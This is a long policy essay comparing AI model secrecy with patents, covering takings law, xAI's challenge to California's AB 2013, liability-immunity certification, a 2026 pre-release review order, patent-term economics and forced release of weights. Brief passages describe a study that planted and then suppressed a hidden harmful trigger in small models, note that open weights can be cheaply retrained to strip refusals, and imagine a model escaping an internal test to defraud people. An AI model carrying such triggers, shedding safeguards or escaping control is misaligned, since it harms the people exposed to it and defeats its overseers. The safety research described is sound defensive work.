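A government that takes over some of this control will affect other people too. Adam Thierer argues against such a takeover in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in developers or a portion of their profits. Thierer treats such stakes as a soft form of nationalisation. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that firms find out by competing. A government that part-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He also expects harm to free speech.

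Thierer would address worries about AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. His argument therefore counts against an order that lets officials pick who may use a model, but much less against a safety test that all developers must pass. It also depends on existing competition. If one company had a model that nobody else could match, leaving that company alone would preserve less of the experimentation he values.

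### When the government must pay for a secret

The US government may have to pay a developer for making it give up a secret, even when the government has a good reason. The Supreme Court explained when payment is required in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, its 1984 ruling on trade secrets and the Takings Clause.

Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to submit data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could use one company's data when it considered a competitor's product. In *Monsanto*, the Court held that the EPA owed compensation for using data this way if a company had submitted it while the statute promised secrecy. But a company that submitted data without that promise, knowing the agency might use it, had traded the data for permission to sell. The decision therefore protects trade secrets but also shows how a state might bargain for them.

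When the government has made no such trade, Musser explains, courts consider a takings claim in two stages. A regulation that destroys all economically beneficial use of a property can automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City*, weighing how much value the owner lost, whether the owner had invested in the reasonable expectation of keeping the property, and what kind of action the government took.

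Musser knows of only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. The two judges in the federal appeals court's majority disagreed about why it failed. One thought that publishing a secret destroys it completely, so the law was an automatic taking. The other would have limited that rule to land but thought the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway. Because they disagreed, the case gives later courts little guidance on which disclosures are allowed.

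The court struck down the whole Massachusetts law because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation. The pesticide statute in *Monsanto* sent disputes about value to arbitration and left the courts as a last resort. Musser recommends a similar procedure for AI. That procedure would make a disclosure law more likely to survive a court challenge, but perhaps very expensive, since an arbitrator might have to price secrets that make up most of a company's value. Requiring companies to show the secrets only to a regulator that keeps them confidential should cost far less, because competitors would learn nothing.

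A developer that avoided the patent bargain may thus have better constitutional protection than Merck. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. The difference makes some practical sense, because a patent owner subject to a compulsory licence keeps the patent and is paid, whereas a secret is permanently lost once it is published.

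The protection has exceptions. Governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and American states have traditionally had more freedom to limit property rights to protect public health. A regulator can also follow *Monsanto* and refuse to promise secrecy when it asks for information in return for a licence. Some scholars think this would defeat any claim for compensation. Others reply that the government may not make a company give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence.

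### xAI's suit against California

xAI has brought the takings argument against a California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. It lists twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law applies to models released since 2022 and makes no exception for trade secrets.

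xAI sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a brief summary that it said revealed no secrets, but it argued that AB 2013 demanded more. In its complaint, as quoted by the National Law Review, the company said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how xAI trains its models.

Hattingh (2026) doubted this before the court ruled, in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. A developer can say that it filters its data without describing the filter. California could also present disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, and a developer is free to refuse that condition. That would make AB 2013 resemble a bargain, but Hattingh concedes that the argument is much weaker for services a company has provided since 2022, because the company has already provided them and can no longer opt out.

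xAI also claimed that it had invested in the expectation of secrecy. Hattingh answers that AI regulation was in its infancy at the time, so the company could not reasonably assume that none would follow. He warns that such expectations harden as developers build businesses around them. A state that means to set conditions on AI secrets therefore has a reason to announce them early.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's lawsuit continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had mostly described the AI industry. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The law firm Jones Walker notes that OpenAI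 and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which leaves xAI to explain why its case is different. The ruling allows xAI to try again with better evidence.

xAI came closer with its argument that California was unlawfully compelling it to speak. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win, though this was not enough to suspend the law. *Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws** reports that lawyers who support disclosure fear this claim more than the takings claim, because a broad ruling on speech could threaten nearly any law that makes companies publish information.

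xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

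A win for California would not settle whether legislators could make developers publish model weights. xAI's takings claim failed in March because the company could not connect a general summary to a particular secret. A developer ordered to publish its weights could name the exact files, show how it protects them and point to what customers pay to use them.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

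A voluntary exchange avoids much of this trouble, since a developer that gives something up for a benefit it wants has weaker grounds to say that the state took it. Ball proposes such an exchange. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, it would be immune from tort claims for damages by people harmed when a user misused its model.

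Ball offers immunity because he thinks tort law is poorly suited to general-purpose technologies. People who lose money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He imagines a world where apes gain human intelligence by drinking water from a spring, and asks whether whoever sells the water should be liable for everything the drinkers then do with their minds. He also cites estimates that only about half the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85 per cent under the US scheme for vaccine injuries.

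The immunity would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people. A private body could withdraw the immunity from a developer that broke its rules. If the body was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball hopes this would stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. He would also consider limiting the immunity to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage.

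Injured people would give up the chance to sue the developer, which may be the only party with enough money to pay them. In exchange, the public should get better precautions before anyone is hurt. As with patents, the legislature would agree to this on the public's behalf.

Developers would be free to decline certification and keep the liability they have now, which limits what the state could ask in exchange for immunity. If courts turned out to be lenient towards developers, immunity would be worth little and few would join. Ball's terms concern safety, and certified developers would keep control of their models indefinitely. A legislature could ask for more, but a company would be unlikely to give up its model weights to avoid lawsuits it might win.

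### Review before release under the June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up another exchange, at least on paper. As Reddy (2026) describes it in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. A developer may ask whether an unreleased model falls under the framework, give the government up to thirty days of access before release, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get to use the model early. The government learns what the model can do before the public has it, while the developer learns whether the framework covers the model and gains some influence over who gets early access.

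By its terms, the order did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably comply, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A small group of approved cyber defenders later regained access to Mythos. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release.

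The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank argues that Anthropic's treatment was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the administration took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries most that a president could use the same power to help allies, for example by giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other's.

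Reddy thinks incentives would lead developers to join the framework even without a threat. The test is classified, so a company can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. Early access for partners is also commercially valuable. After what happened to Anthropic, he finds it unlikely that developers would ignore the framework because it has no penalties.

The timing weakens part of this criticism. The administration reportedly finished the framework only in early August, so the June export controls cannot have punished Anthropic for refusing to join it. OpenAI described the limit on GPT-5.6 as a request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called it bad news. These events show that the government could restrict a release by other means, so any developer would hesitate to decline a request.

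An inventor who dislikes the terms of a patent can keep the invention secret and still sell the product, but a developer that refuses review before release has no assurance that it can still sell its product. The inventor can also read the terms in a public statute, while the administration has not published the August framework. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set the rules itself, require disclosure of any restriction, and create a right to challenge restrictions in court.

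## Why patents expire and how their length is set

Almost every country now grants patents the same 20-year term, whether the invention is a drug or a corkscrew. That length came more from custom and negotiation than from any estimate of what inventors need.

### From 14 years to 20

England's Statute of Monopolies limited patents to 14 years. The common explanation is that an apprenticeship lasted about seven years, so an inventor could train two sets of apprentices in the new trade before competitors could enter it. This suited a system meant mainly to bring new industries into the country.

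The US Congress kept 14 years as the maximum in its first patent law in 1790. From 1836, inventors who had not earned a reasonable return could ask for seven more years. Congress ended these extensions for new patents in 1861 and set a single term of 17 years, which historians usually explain as a compromise between 14 and 21 years.

The current patent term comes from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on minimum standards for intellectual property. It requires members to protect inventions for at least 20 years from the filing date, and it forbids them to treat some fields of technology worse than others. US patents used to last 17 years from the date they were granted. In 1995 the United States switched to 20 years from filing, so the time an inventor spent waiting for the grant began to count toward the term.

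### Nordhaus's trade-off

In *The Optimal Life of a Patent* (1967), the economist William Nordhaus treated the length of a patent as something one could, in principle, calculate. He set out the full model in a 1969 book.

In *Patents and Research Investments*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) describe how a company chooses between research projects. The company multiplies a project's chance of success by the yearly profit and by the number of years it expects to have a monopoly. It goes ahead if the result is at least equal to the cost of the research.

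Suppose a drug would cost $200 million to develop, has a one-in-five chance of working and, if it works, would earn $60 million a year under a patent. Each year of protection is then worth $12 million in expected profit. Ignoring interest, a 14-year term is worth $168 million, so the company drops the project. A 17-year term is worth $204 million, so the company goes ahead and patients might gain a drug they would not otherwise have had.

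Now suppose another drug has the same prospects but costs only $100 million to develop. Its maker would go ahead under either term, so the three extra years would only keep the price high for longer. In Nordhaus's model, the best term is the one at which the benefit of the extra inventions from adding a year equals the harm from another year of monopoly prices on inventions that people would have had anyway.

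Interest matters too, because a company values distant profits less than early ones. If a patent earns a steady profit and *r* is the yearly discount rate, a term of *T* years captures this share of what a permanent right would be worth today:

share = 1 − e^(−rT)

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a 20-year patent is worth about 63 per cent as much as a permanent one, and a 40-year patent about 86 per cent as much.

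If a drug earns its owner $100 million a year in monopoly profit, a permanent patent on it would be worth $2 billion today. A 20-year patent would be worth about $1.26 billion and a 40-year patent about $1.73 billion. Doubling the term from 20 to 40 years therefore raises the present value of the inventor's reward by about $465 million, or 37 per cent. To fund that increase, buyers pay another $2 billion in higher prices over the added 20 years, and people who cannot afford the drug go without it for twice as long.

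Buyers may discount future payments as well. If they also use 5 per cent, the extra payments cost them $465 million in today's money, the same amount the inventor gains, and the net loss to society comes from the people who go without. But some economists think society should discount the future at 2 per cent or less. At 2 per cent, the same payments cost about $1.1 billion today, more than twice what they are worth to the inventor, which makes a long patent an expensive way to reward invention.

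### What the best term depends on

Under the same model, the best patent length differs by industry. Budish and colleagues point out that drugs should have longer patents than software if companies would write most new software without patents but would not develop most new drugs without them. A single term is probably too long for some inventions and too short for others. Countries have little room to correct this because TRIPS does not let them set a term below 20 years for software patents.

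How long a patent should last also depends on the size of the market. Boldrin and Levine (2016) conclude in *IP and Market Size* that countries should reduce protection as markets grow, whether through economic growth or trade treaties. A company that can sell to more people recovers the same research cost in fewer years. TRIPS set a long minimum patent term even though it was part of a trade agreement that opened markets.

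*A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* argues that the trade-off begins only above some minimum term. Nordhaus assumed that all inventions happen at one fixed time, but a larger reward may also make an invention happen sooner. If a ten-year patent would lead someone to invent a device in 2040, but a 15-year patent would lead them to invent it in 2030, the longer patent would give the public the device ten years earlier and let them copy it freely from 2045 instead of 2050. Lengthening a very short term can therefore benefit everybody. This is a good argument against very short patents, but it does not show that 20 years is the right length.

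Calculating the best patent term requires knowing how much more research companies do when patents last longer. Economists have mostly tried to measure this by studying changes to patent law. Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara found no increase in research by Japanese firms after Japan strengthened its patents in 1988. Yi Qian studied drug patent laws in 26 countries, and Josh Lerner studied major patent policy changes in 60 countries over 150 years. Neither found a measurable increase in domestic research.

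These results are weaker evidence against patents than they look. Companies develop drugs for a world market, so a longer patent in one small country barely changes what they can expect to earn. A change in a large country might lead foreign companies to do more research, which a study of domestic firms would miss.

David Abrams studied the American switch to a term of 20 years from filing and found that an extra 114 days of protection went with 21 per cent more patent applications, which would imply 66 per cent more for a full year. But inventors had timed their applications around the change, and Abrams accepts that this could explain most or all of the increase. Budish and colleagues concluded in 2016 that, after almost half a century of work, economists had "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on whether longer patents encourage innovation. Nordhaus's model explains what a legislature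 should weigh when it sets the term, but nobody has been able to measure how much extra invention a longer term produces, which is the model's most important number.

### Nozick and the time to independent discovery

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, supported a time limit on patents without weighing their harms against their benefits. He accepted a weak version of Locke's proviso, under which people may not own something if owning it leaves others worse off than when they were free to use it. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms does not violate this proviso. Patients could not have had the drug without him, and anyone else can still buy the chemicals.

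A patent also restricts people who discover the same drug by themselves. They would have had it without the first inventor, so the patent does make them worse off. Nozick concluded that independent inventors should be free to use and sell what they invent, although they might have to prove that they did not copy it.

This exception would rarely help anyone, because people seldom try to reinvent something they already know about. Nozick therefore asked what would have happened if the first inventor had never made the invention. Somebody else would probably have made it eventually, and he suggested a time limit on patents as a "rough rule of thumb" for how long that would have taken. Until then, the patent takes nothing from others that they would otherwise have had.

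The telephone is a hard case for Nozick's rule. On 14 February 1876, the US Patent Office received papers from both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray describing a telephone. Bell got the patent, which lasted 17 years. If the two men worked independently, which historians still dispute, the rule would have let Gray sell his own telephones. It would also have ended Bell's patent almost immediately, since the public would have had a telephone in 1876 without Bell.

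But both men hoped for a patent. If patents ended whenever a rival was close behind, fewer people might enter such a race, and the invention might come later. How long independent discovery takes therefore depends partly on the patents other inventors expect to receive. Nozick did not say whether to imagine a world with or without patents.

If Machlup was right that the secrets in patents would soon have come out anyway, 20 years is usually longer than Nozick's rule allows.

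Nozick's test can also conflict with Nordhaus's model. Suppose someone spends a week on a problem and, by luck, discovers something nobody else would have found for 50 years. The inventor needs little reward, but Nozick would allow a very long patent. Conversely, a compound that any good chemist would soon have found may need ten years of expensive trials before anyone can sell it. Nordhaus's model would support a long patent if companies would not otherwise pay for the trials, but Nozick's test would support a short one unless independent discovery includes doing the trials.

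Nozick's reasoning also applies to physical property. He imagined someone who finds the entire supply of a medicinal substance in a remote place. Others would probably have found it eventually, so he suggested that the finder's right to leave it to heirs might be limited. *Nozick on Intellectual Property* (2026) concludes that his approach could justify time limits on other physical property too. This is surprising for a philosopher known for defending strong property rights, though he expected that a free market would not actually violate the Lockean proviso.

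### Drugs that take too long to test

A 20-year patent gives a drug company less than 20 years of protected sales because part of the term passes while the company tests the drug on patients. An applicant for a drug patent must give a credible reason to expect the drug to work, such as laboratory tests, but generally does not need data from human trials, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. Companies file early because a rival might file first or the compound might become public and no longer count as new.

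Budish, Roin and Williams investigated whether this discourages companies from developing drugs that need long trials in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). They studied cancer because a trial must normally show that patients live longer, which takes more time when patients would live for years anyway. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took three years, with a median follow-up of about 13 months. Another, for early prostate cancer, took 18 years, with a median follow-up of about nine years. A private company paid for the first trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

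The three economists matched a register of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival records. They divided cancers into 201 groups by organ and by how far the disease had spread. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread to other parts of the body, although only about 10 per cent of patients with these cancers lived for five years. About 6,000 trials were for cancers that had not spread, where about 70 per cent of patients lived that long. Only about 500 trials tried to prevent cancer. Across the groups, each 10-percentage-point increase in the five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials.

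Early cancers might have fewer trials because they are harder to treat, or because patients with late cancers are more willing to pay. To test this, the economists compared blood cancers with other cancers. For leukaemia and lymphoma, US regulators accept blood counts and similar measures as early evidence that a drug works, so trials can be short even when patients survive for a long time. Among these cancers, those with better survival did not have fewer trials. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway, blood cancers had about as many trials as the others, which suggests that blood cancers are not just easier to study.

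This comparison shows that shorter trials attract research, but society also has good reason to prefer a drug that arrives sooner, so the economists compared private research with public research. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 per cent, and the drop in private trials was 4.4 percentage points larger. Almost every trial that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor was public. All six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer either had trials with public funding or had relied on an early measure instead of survival.

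The economists then estimated how much longer patients would have lived if survival for other cancers had improved in the same way as for blood cancers. Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total. At $100,000 a year, that is worth $89 billion, but the economists call the figure rough, and their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate also includes the benefit of getting drugs sooner, so it does not measure only the harm done when companies avoid long projects.

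Patents may not be the main cause either. Managers may neglect long projects because they or their investors care too much about quick profits, and the study could not separate this from the effect of the patent term. In their 2016 paper, the economists calculated that an extra year of patent protection would increase research by 7 to 24 per cent if patents caused the whole effect, but they called that assumption very strong. The study is good evidence that companies neglect drugs with long trials, but only suggestive evidence that a different patent term would change this.

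### Extending the term for drugs

The American extensions of up to five years already restore some of the lost time. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the owner of a qualifying drug patent can get an extra half-year for each year the drug spent in clinical trials, but total protection after approval cannot exceed 14 years. Crouch (2019), on the patent blog Patently-O, explains that only trial time after the patent was granted counts, so the extension does not restore all the lost time.

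The table applies these rules to trials of three and 18 years, the lengths of the two prostate cancer trials. It assumes that the company obtains its patent just before the trial and starts selling as soon as the trial ends. With a trial of *L* years, the share becomes 1 − e^(−r(T−L)). The percentages are the company's share of the value of a permanent right, counted from the first sale, at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

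| Rule | Three-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years from filing | 17 years of protected sales, 57% | 2 years, 10% |
| 20 years from filing, with the US extension | 17 years, 57% | 7 years, 30% |
| 20 years from first sale | 20 years, 63% | 20 years, 63% |

The extension helps the drug with the long trial, but its owner still gets less than half as many years of protected sales. Budish and colleagues think the law moves in the right direction but should go further. In their model, drugs with longer trials should get more years of protection after approval. A company will take on a long trial only if it expects the drug to be very profitable, which usually means the drug is also valuable to patients. The economists acknowledge that this conclusion depends on simplified assumptions about which inventions are possible.

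A government could achieve much the same result without changing patents. Medicines regulators can refuse to approve competing versions of a drug for a set period after they approve the original. Since 2010, the United States has set this period at 12 years for biologic drugs, which are made using living cells. The period starts at approval, so a long trial does not shorten it.

The economists also examine two other remedies, public subsidies for long projects and trials that use early measures in place of survival. Unlike a change to the patent term, these would help even if impatient managers were the real problem. But early measures can mislead, because a drug that lowers the level of a protein associated with prostate cancer does not necessarily help patients live longer. Longer protection also has a risk, since stronger patents may hold back later researchers, according to the summary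 of the study in the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015).

### Follow-on patents

Drug companies can also extend their control with follow-on patents, which cover later changes such as a new tablet, a different dose or a combination with another medicine. Each follow-on patent has its own 20-year term but does not extend the patent on the original molecule. Once the original patent ends, other firms may sell the old version if no other patent covers it. But if doctors have moved their patients to the new version, the right to sell the old one may be worth little. A rival may also need a patented manufacturing method to make the drug at a competitive price.

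Lin (2021), in *Recommendations for Statutory Reform of the Patent Term Extension System*, writes that protection for drugs has effectively grown to nearly twice the standard 20 years. This figure is not a reliable measure of how long a drug monopoly usually lasts, because Lin was arguing for reform in a report for a New York University law clinic, and because a drug's last patent can expire long after the first competitor arrives.

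Nordhaus's trade-off applies to each follow-on patent separately. If a company would not have developed a safer version of its drug without a new patent, patients may gain more than they lose. If the change is trivial and the patent mainly delays competition, patients pay higher prices and gain little. A patent office decides whether a change is new and inventive enough for a patent, not whether the company needed another 20 years of protection to pay for it.

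### Clinical data in return for an extension

Morten regards each extension as a second bargain with the public and proposes that the owner should get the extra years only if it publishes late-stage trial data on the product's safety and effectiveness. Companies already give this data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, but much of it stays secret. The original patent could not have contained the data, because the company applied for the patent before the trials.

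These data are often more valuable than the description of the molecule. The legal scholar Syed distinguishes knowledge of a new drug compound from the evidence that it is safe and works in people. He argues that the evidence explains the industry's economics, and that governments should reward companies for producing it instead of granting drug patents. Morten's more modest proposal would leave patents in place. Doctors could use the published data to choose treatments, researchers could build on them, and outsiders could check the FDA's decisions.

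Companies would probably object that rivals could use the data too, for example to win approval in countries that do not protect it. Morten replies that he would require only a small part of what companies give the FDA, and that this would not much weaken their reasons to do research. A company that valued secrecy more than the extra years could also decline the extension and keep its original patent. Extensions can bring in billions of dollars, so many companies would probably accept, but one with only a few months to gain might not. The public would then still get no data on some of the drugs it most wanted to check.

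## What an expiry date for control of an AI model would do

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 20-year term like a patent's would end its control of the model in 2043. An expiry date would have to come much sooner to affect an AI developer. The law would also have to make the developer hand something over, because there are no published instructions that others could follow to build the model.

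### What would have to expire

A legislature could make trade secret protection and contractual bans on distillation lapse for each model after a fixed period. The model would stay on the same servers, but rivals could then distil it openly for as long as the developer kept selling access to it.

The public would get the model itself only if the law ordered the developer to publish the weights. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) treats weights as one of several components of an AI system, including computing power, data, source code and the people who build it, and argues that opening the weights is not enough while computing power and datasets stay closed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data. People who downloaded GPT-4's weights could run and adapt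 the model, but they would not learn how OpenAI made it.

They would also need expensive hardware. The weights of xAI's Grok 2.5 model fill about 500 gigabytes, and running it takes eight processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. Cloud companies and universities can run a model that large and could offer it to everyone else, much as generic manufacturers supply patients who could not make a drug themselves.

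### How quickly the profit falls

The formula for the value of a patent assumed a steady yearly profit. An AI model earns less as better ones appear. If its profit falls continuously at a rate *d* a year, the profit after *t* years is e^(−dt) of what it was at the start. Discounting shrinks it by a further e^(−rt), so the two rates add up, and a term of *T* years captures this share of the value of permanent control:

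share = 1 − e^(−(r+d)T)

The table gives this share at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The values of *d* are assumptions because developers do not publish profits for each model.

| *d* | Profit left after one year | Six-month term | One-year term | Three-year term | 20-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (steady profit) | 100% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 24% | 42% | 81% | over 99% |
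| 1 | 37% | 41% | 65% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2 | 14% | 64% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |

If *d* is 1, a developer captures almost two-thirds of the value in one year and nearly all of it in three. A 20-year term would hardly limit the developer at any of the assumed rates of decline.

A short term could still discourage investment, because falling profits shrink the whole reward. Suppose a model starts out earning $100 million a year. Permanent control would be worth $2 billion if profits stayed steady, but only about $95 million if *d* is 1. A one-year term would reduce that to $62 million and a three-year term to $91 million. A developer that had to spend $80 million on training would therefore go ahead under a three-year term but not a one-year term. Nordhaus's trade-off still applies, but the choice of term matters mainly within the first few years.

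If a government has to compensate the developer for a late release, the formula also understates what the developer would ask for. In this example, it values the control remaining after three years at about $5 million, but it counts only the old model's own sales. Free weights might also take customers from the developer's newer, cheaper models, and rivals could study the weights for methods the developer still uses.

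### How long a model stays ahead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

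These figures suggest that a model's advantage fades quickly, but they do not measure *d*. Customers may keep paying for a model that has fallen to second place, and the new leader may belong to the same company.

How soon somebody publishes weights for an equally good model matters more to the public. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The difference was 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

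*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Epoch's index, the real lag is nearer eight months.

A developer forced to publish its weights after three years would therefore release a model that the public could have replaced with a better one long before. But this depends on companies continuing to publish weights voluntarily. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's table include Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which could stop releasing weights at any time. A legal expiry date would at least guarantee the public an old model if voluntary releases ended.

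Nozick would end a patent at about the time somebody else would have made the invention, which for an AI model would mean a term of months. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is an imperfect guide, because a model distilled from a closed one is not an independent discovery. Nobel and his co-authors describe DeepSeek's models as built on the Western systems they rival. Closed competitors that train their own models may be a better guide, and they too usually catch up within months.

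But Nozick's limit protects independent inventors, and a developer's secrecy does not restrict them. If the law created a monopoly, a legislature could use his argument to decide how long it should last, but the argument is not a reason to make a developer hand over its weights.

### Releasing the weights after a delay

xAI has come closest to adopting an expiry date voluntarily. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it planned to open earlier versions once the newest was fully mature, which Musk expected within a few months, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*. It had already published Grok-1 in March 2024 under a permissive licence. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024.

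xAI's later release of Grok 2 gave users less freedom than an expired patent does. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allowed free use for research and non-commercial projects, required businesses to follow xAI's guidelines, and forbade using the model to train other large models.

A patent expires on a known date even if its owner no longer wants it to, but a developer can miss its own date for releasing a model. Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would open source Grok 3 in about six months. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that he confirmed the plan in February 2026 by answering "Yes" to a question on X. Months after the promised date, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* found no sign of the model on Hugging Face, where developers usually publish weights.

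Other leading American developers have done less with their old models. In 2026, more than three years after GPT-4's release, Epoch's table still listed it as available only through an API. The weights OpenAI published in August 2025 were for a new model, gpt-oss. OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Meta had published its Llama models for years, but by then it had delayed its largest one and suggested that future models might stay closed.

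A legal term would also need a starting date. If it ran from public release, a developer could avoid it by using its best model only inside the company. If each update started a new term, the developer could always keep its latest version closed, much as drug companies use follow-on patents to move patients to a newer tablet. Starting the term at the end of training would cover models used only internally, but a regulator would then have to know about models that nobody outside the company had seen.

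### Publishing a small version early

A government could instead let developers keep their main models closed but require them to release smaller ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that every developer of a leading model publish an "analog model" one to three months after the main model's launch. The analog model would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights as the main model, a similar design and the same training data, and would also be trained on the main model's answers. The developer would check it for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and the licence would have to allow broad use.

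The purpose is to help safety research. If methods for controlling a small model also work on a larger model in the same family, outside researchers could develop them without access to the larger model's secret weights. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion weights, then found an adjustment to its internal calculations that suppressed the behaviour. When they transferred this adjustment to models three and six times larger, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 5 per cent.

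Another experiment transferred similar adjustments to a model with eight billion weights. The largest commercial models are probably many times bigger, and Upadhyay and colleagues concede that models of that size may behave in ways a small model does not. An analog could still be useful for research, but if it passed a safety test, that would be only weak evidence that the large model is safe.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with eight billion weights would cost about $93,000, or 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a leading model. This is probably too low. They acknowledge that, with the same training data, cost should rise in proportion to size. On that basis an analog would cost 0.5 to 5 per cent as much as the main model, five to 50 times their estimate. They answer that the developer can reuse its data and infrastructure, but it would still have to pay for the additional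 computing.

The paper compares its plan with the rules that let generic drug makers enter the market after a patent ends. But a generic contains the same drug as the original, while an analog must be too weak to compete with the main model. The analog also arrives near the start of the developer's control. The plan is more like an inventor's duty to publish than the expiry of a patent, and it would leave the developer's monopoly on the full model intact.

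### Release when the developer retires a model

Some patent laws expect owners to make or supply their inventions, and may let others do so if the owners do not. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to publish a model's weights when it stopped offering the model. The developer would lose no direct sales, and people who had built products or research around the model could keep using it. Locke complained about a similar situation, in which booksellers held the rights to good books and left them out of print.

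A developer could avoid the rule by keeping an old model available to a few customers at a very high price instead of fully retiring it. The law would therefore have to define retirement as the end of sales to the general public on ordinary terms.

A harder problem is that a developer might withdraw a model because it is dangerous. Export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If a rule had treated every withdrawal as retirement, Anthropic would have had to publish the weights that the government wanted to keep from foreigners.

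### Released weights cannot be recalled

When a drug's patent ends, medicines regulators still decide who may sell the drug, and they can order a recall of a bad batch. Nobody has that power over model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button". Anyone can cheaply train an open-weight model a little more to remove its refusals, and users can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

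Age alone does not make a model safe. Some of its abilities become less dangerous as defenders improve their protections, for instance by repairing software flaws that it can exploit. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous until the defences against pathogens improve. A legislature that set a three-year term now would be ordering the release of models that no one has yet built or tested.

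If people can already download equally capable models, publishing an old one adds little danger. It also adds little benefit, except for people who depend on that particular model or want to study it. Both the public benefit and the danger of a release are greatest when nothing comparable is available.

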